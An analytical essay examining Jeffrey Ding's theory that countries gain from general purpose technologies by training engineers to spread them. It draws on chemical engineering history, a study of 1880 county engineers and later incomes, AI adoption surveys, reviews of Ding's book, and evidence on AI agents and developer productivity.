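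The specialized engineering firms are another difficulty for Ding's argument, because after the Second World War they sold American know-how to foreign producers. A country could therefore get modern plants without first training a large profession of its own. Training still mattered, since the sellers needed engineers to design the plants and the buyers needed competent people to run them. But if a country can buy the results of another's training, training is a better guide to who leads, and for how long, than to who benefits in the end.

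### Engineers and county incomes

The best statistical evidence that engineers matter for growth comes from a comparison of American counties. Valencia Caicedo and Maloney (2020), in *Engineering Growth*, used the 1880 census to find the share of engineers in each county, and then looked at average household income in the same counties in 2000. They had usable data for 1,905 counties. In simplified form, they estimated

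income in 2000 = a + b × engineers in 1880 + c × patents + other factors

where b measures how much richer a county is today if it had more engineers in 1880, and c does the same for patents granted between 1890 and 1910. The other factors include literacy, schooling, lawyers, doctors, railways, manufacturing and climate.

Engineers may have moved to places that were going to become rich anyway. To address this, Valencia Caicedo and Maloney used distance to the land-grant colleges, which Congress began funding in 1862 and which later trained many of the country's engineers. Counties nearer to one of these colleges had more engineers in 1880. The colleges' locations seem to have had little to do with local demand, and counties near them had no more manufacturing in 1850 or 1860 than others did. Differences in the number of engineers that come only from distance to a college are therefore less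 likely to reflect a county's existing prospects. This method gave about the same result, which also held when they left out the counties that contained the colleges and when they compared only counties that had been formal candidates for one.

Ding relied on the 2017 version of *Engineering Growth*. In that version, a county one standard deviation above the average in engineers (a fairly typical gap between counties) had 16% higher income in 2000, and the figure for patents was 10%. In the 2020 version, both figures were about 11%. The published article (Maloney and Valencia Caicedo 2022) gives 10% for engineers in its abstract and treats patenting as one of its controls, with no separate figure for it. The later versions do not support the claim that engineers mattered more than patents.

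Ding's own wording is more careful than that. He says that engineers affected income more than patenting, and infers that their skills had more to do with adopting technology than with inventing it. The evidence supports this reading well. Valencia Caicedo and Maloney estimate that only 15% of the engineers' effect on income worked through patents. States with more engineers also adopted tractors and hybrid corn sooner, and more of their homes had personal computers in 1993.

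A one-standard-deviation increase in literacy was associated with 51% higher income, a much larger association than for engineers, though the college method does not apply to the literacy figure. The study does not support neglecting basic schooling in favor of engineering colleges.

The study also includes no graduates of MIT's chemical engineering course, which began eight years after the census. The study is evidence for Ding's general view of engineers, and perhaps for his account of machine tools, but it cannot show that chemical engineers gave the United States an advantage over Germany.

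One of Valencia Caicedo and Maloney's international comparisons counts against Ding's argument. By their figures, the United States had 84 engineers with degrees for every 100,000 male workers around 1900. The northern states had 160, France had 200 and Germany had 250, about three times the US figure. Ding could reply that a count of degrees misses the many Americans who learned engineering on the job, and that his argument depends on ordinary machinists as well as graduates. Even so, if training explains why America did better with fewer graduate engineers per worker, the difference must be in what American engineers learned and how closely their teachers worked with industry, and Ding has measured neither.

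## What the chemical engineering case implies for AI

Ding applies his theory to AI, which he considers a general purpose technology. He argues that countries gain most from such technologies by adopting them widely, and that wide adoption takes many competent engineers. He concludes that a country that wants to benefit from AI should train more people to apply it. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, an interview with Wang (2025), he recommended supporting community colleges and programmes that certify particular skills.

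Ding's standard is modest. In *AI diffusion*, an interview with the Swiss bank UBS, he describes a developer who can take a freely available model, train it further on one industry's data, and build a prototype to show how a company could use it. His example in The Wire China is Yuan Wenkai, who went to an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong, became an expert in automation and now runs a logistics warehouse. Ding thinks a country needs many people like Yuan, even though Yuan is unlikely to invent a new kind of AI.

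For the first step, Ding relies on patents and job advertisements. AI patents are cited by inventors in a wider range of fields than biotechnology or blockchain patents are, and job advertisements show a similar pattern. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues study generative AI, which produces text, images and code. They find growing use, rapid improvement and a stream of new products that depend on it, such as software agents that handle medical paperwork. They still call the evidence suggestive, partly because nobody knows whether most firms will reorganize to take advantage of it.

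The argument is about economic growth. Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that the argument has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. For example, a short lead in AI for cyberattacks might be valuable long before the rest of the economy had adopted AI.

### Why Ding favours the United States

Ding concludes in his book that the United States is currently better placed than China to train the people AI needs. One of his measures is the number of universities with at least one researcher who has published at an established AI conference, which was 159 in the United States and 29 in China. He also sorted the indicators in global technology rankings into innovation, which includes the research spending of a country's top three firms, and diffusion, which includes links between universities and industry. China ranked around the top ten on innovation,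 but its average rank on diffusion was in the 40s. Chinese firms were also far behind American ones in using industrial software and cloud computing, which many AI systems need.

The university count is an odd measure for this theory because publishing at an AI conference is research, while the theory is about people who apply research. Yuan's vocational school would not count, no matter how many warehouse managers it trained. Ding reasonably treats the measure as a low bar that shows how many places could teach the subject, but counting the people who can do the job he described to UBS would be a much better test.

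Income may explain much of the rest. Ding acknowledges that one simpler explanation for China's position is that richer countries adopt new technology faster because their firms have more to spend. If so, China could train many more engineers and still see slow adoption among poor firms in its inland provinces. Ding answers that Japan was rich and still fell behind in computing because it lacked software engineers. That shows income isn't enough, but we can't judge from one country how much income matters compared with training.

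In December 2025, on Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he still argued, as he had in the book, that implementation matters more than innovation. He told UBS that the United States has "a much larger margin to fail" and that Chinese companies are less willing to pay for AI subscriptions. His main worry about American policy is that the government is restricting international students and reducing support for community colleges. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) gives three ways to get more AI workers: train more students at American institutions, attract and keep more people from abroad, and encourage capable workers to switch from other fields. Limits on foreign students can hurt the first two.

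China also trains people outside its best universities. Since 2019 its "1+X" scheme has let students add vocational certificates to a diploma. But some of the certificates are for occupations far removed from AI, such as elderly care, so their total number is a poor guide to AI skills.

### How many businesses use AI?

Baily and colleagues collect several American surveys, and the answers are far apart.

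| Survey | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | March 2026 | About 17% of firms use AI |
| McKinsey | November 2025 | 88% of firms use AI |
| Gallup | Late 2025 | 50% of workers have used AI at work, 13% use it daily |
| Pew Research Center | September 2025 | 21% of workers use AI for at least some of their work |

The Census Bureau's sample represents American firms in general, very few of which are large, while McKinsey's includes many large corporations. Large companies therefore seem to use AI far more than small ones. Ding's theory is about a technology spreading to small firms as well, so 17% is the more relevant figure to it.

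Ding would rather ignore such surveys, because people interpret "using AI" differently and exaggerate. He prefers job advertisements and the amount of text and other data that companies pay to have AI models process. In May 2026, 31% of job advertisements in the American information sector mentioned AI skills, up from 10% in 2021. The average across all sectors was 7%. This looks like an early stage of diffusion, with heavy use in the industry that writes software and little elsewhere.

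Commentators disagree about China. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) takes an American survey as evidence that China is strong at AI in the physical world, including robots and manufacturing. In Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Elizabeth Economy and Martin Chorzempa discuss why China may be less far ahead in adoption than many people assume. These views are compatible if China does well in factories and the United States does well in offices. Ding accepts that China spreads some technologies quickly, especially those the government can push (such as high-speed rail) and cheap consumer services (such as mobile payments). He thinks AI is different because each business has to decide that it is worth buying.

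### Does AI have unit operations?

The computer scientist Michael Jordan compared a new engineering field with chemical engineering in his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. If the comparison is good, AI should have something like unit operations. Here are some candidates, with invented examples.

| Step | In a hospital | In an insurance company |
|---|---|---|
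| Retrieval | Find the parts of a patient's record that bear on a question | Find the clauses that bear on a claim |
| Fine-tuning | Train a general model further on radiology reports | Train it further on past claims |
| Distillation | Make a smaller model that runs on a ward computer | Make a smaller model that sorts claims cheaply |
| Evaluation | Compare the model's answers with doctors' | Compare them with experienced claims handlers' |

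These steps do recur, and someone who has learned them in a hospital could use them in an insurance company. But chemical engineers can also calculate results in advance, such as the size of heat exchanger a plant will need. AI developers can make similar forecasts about training, because a model's general performance improves fairly predictably with its size and the data and computing power used to train it. A hospital has no equation for how often a model will misread its records, though. Someone has to test the model there, and again when the supplier changes it.

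AI skills also go out of date faster than chemical engineering skills. Baily and colleagues report that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. At that rate, a model that cost $64 million to train when a student started a four-year degree would cost $1 million at graduation. Heat-transfer coefficients for steam do not change so quickly. Ding's enthusiasm for certificates therefore looks sensible, since people can retake a short course when the methods change. Rapid change also makes it harder to standardize a syllabus nationally, as American universities did with unit operations.

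A larger difference is that much of AI's generality is in the product. An evaporator for sugar juice cannot refine crude oil, so the general knowledge lay with chemical engineers, who had to design new equipment for each industry. A bank and a hospital can subscribe to the same AI model. They are buying expertise from outside, much as chemical producers did when they bought complete plants from specialized engineering firms. AI may therefore require fewer engineers per adopting firm than chemical processing did, though each firm still needs people who understand its work well enough to reorganize it.

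### What reviewers object to

In October 2025 the journal *Asia Policy* published four reviews of Ding's book with his reply, under the title *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that the theory explains the past but is of limited use for the future, because nobody can reliably identify a general purpose technology in advance. If green technology became more widely used than AI, a country would probably need different institutions to spread it. Ding replies that researchers can estimate a technology's generality early by counting how many classes of patent use its vocabulary. I think Drezner's objection is weaker for AI than for most new technologies, because so many kinds of business are already trying AI.

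Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask how to distinguish a good training system from a bad one before its results are known. Ding concedes that he does not specify this. He says that training systems have varied in form, from night lectures at mechanics' institutes to computer science degrees, and that only their function of widening and systematizing engineering knowledge has stayed the same.

This concession matters more than Ding suggests. If community colleges, university degrees and training inside companies can all serve the same function, knowing the function does little to help a government choose among them. The chemical case doesn't settle the choice either. MIT was a leading university whose staff worked closely with Standard Oil, so its history supports ties with industry at least as well as it supports community colleges.

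Drezner also complains that the theory leaves out politics. The gains from diffusion may take decades to arrive, and few politicians plan that far ahead. Ding agrees that politics is a problem, because the benefits are scattered across many firms, while backing one industry has obvious winners. He suggests that decentralized systems may cope better, and cites the workforce programmes in the 2022 US CHIPS and Science Act as an example of long-term investment, provided the government carries them out in full.

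David Kang thinks population explains more than diffusion does. Japan was too small to overtake the United States, whereas China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American income per head to have an equally large economy. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He cites the political scientist Michael Beckley, whose index multiplies GDP by GDP per head. If China had the same GDP as the United States but a quarter of its GDP per head, it would score a quarter as much on that index. The disagreement between Kang and Ding is therefore partly about what it means to catch up.

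Kang makes a better point using one of Ding's own figures. Improvements in total factor productivity accounted for 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007, which is surprising for a country supposedly bad at spreading technology. Ding could answer that copying established methods is easier than adopting a new general purpose technology, but his reply doesn't discuss the figure.

The historian Victor Seow asks who decides what counts as successful adoption. The gap between 17% and 88% in the American surveys shows this is a practical problem. Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly. Ding does not answer that question, which may be the most important one for his theory.

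### When AI does the engineering

Each new refinery or glassworks needed people who knew the methods of chemical engineering, so a shortage of such people could hold the technology back. AI differs because it can already do part of the work of applying AI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development.

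Agents can also finish some much longer jobs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes a programming test on which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 completed a task in 14 hours for $251. The test's designers thought a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. Even at $1,000 a week, a human programmer would have cost $2,000 to $17,000.

These results count against the third step of Ding's argument, that wide adoption takes many engineers. The job he described to UBS, adapting a free model and building a prototype, is a well-defined software task of the kind agents are getting better at. If a small manufacturer can give that job to an agent, the number of engineers nearby matters less, and the price and quality of the available models matter more. Leading-sector theory might then be partly right about AI, because the companies with the best models would be selling engineering skill and could refuse to sell it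 to a rival country. Freely available models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, limit that power.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is probably both a general purpose technology and an "invention in the method of invention", meaning something that makes research cheaper. Generative AI can, for example, fill gaps in imperfect data or simulate a drug trial. Chemical engineering arguably fits that description too, since unit operations gave people a cheaper way to design new processes. But it only helped human designers, whereas an AI agent can do some of the designing. That is a reason to expect AI to spread faster than chemical processing did.

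Their account of the obstacles gives Ding's argument more support. Earlier kinds of AI spread mainly among firms that had been digital from the start and had little to reorganize. Other firms face regulation, high costs and shortages of skilled people. Overcoming such obstacles can take decades. In computing, engineers had the transistor and the basics of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity came about fifty years later.

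### Where people are still the bottleneck

Software development is a good place to look for human bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the cumulative increase as developers added each type of tool. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code, and a release is a finished version for users.

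| AI tools | Increase in commits | Increase in releases |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | About 40% | 10% |
| Plus agents that work alongside the developer | About 140% | About 30% |
| Plus agents that work alone | About 180% | Not estimated |

The fair comparison is between 140% and 30%, which is still a big drop. People often compare 180% with 30% instead, which exaggerates the drop. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly.

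Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by saying that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. For a single stage of work in which both matter equally, a simple version of their model is

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work AI has produced and H is the human effort of checking and finishing it. If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output by only 21%. Even unlimited A raises it by only 26%, because people cannot check the work any faster.

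This finding favours Ding's view, since people who can review, test and finish software become the scarce resource. The effect could weaken as agents do more of the checking. Demirer and colleagues' data run from 2022 into 2026, so much of the evidence comes from older tools. The researchers expect the result to depend on how much of the later stages future models can do.

Training more engineers would not remove every bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may have had no time to find them. If the second explanation is right, the finding supports Ding's view that diffusion is slow, but not his remedy.

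Employment figures are mixed as well. Baily and colleagues cite evidence that growth in demand for programmers slowed noticeably after the release of ChatGPT, which fits the idea that AI is replacing some engineering work. The rise in job advertisements for people with AI skills fits Ding's view that employers need people to apply AI. Both views could be true if firms want fewer people to write routine code and more people to decide what to build and check that it works.

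Good checking may also affect how far AI spreads. Ding told UBS that he has become more interested in AI accidents and in lessons from the chemical industry, nuclear power and aviation. Safety concerns slowed the spread of technology in all three, and he thinks a single serious AI failure could set adoption back by years. A country that saved on engineers by leaving agents unsupervised might adopt AI faster at first, but its adoption might slow after a disaster.
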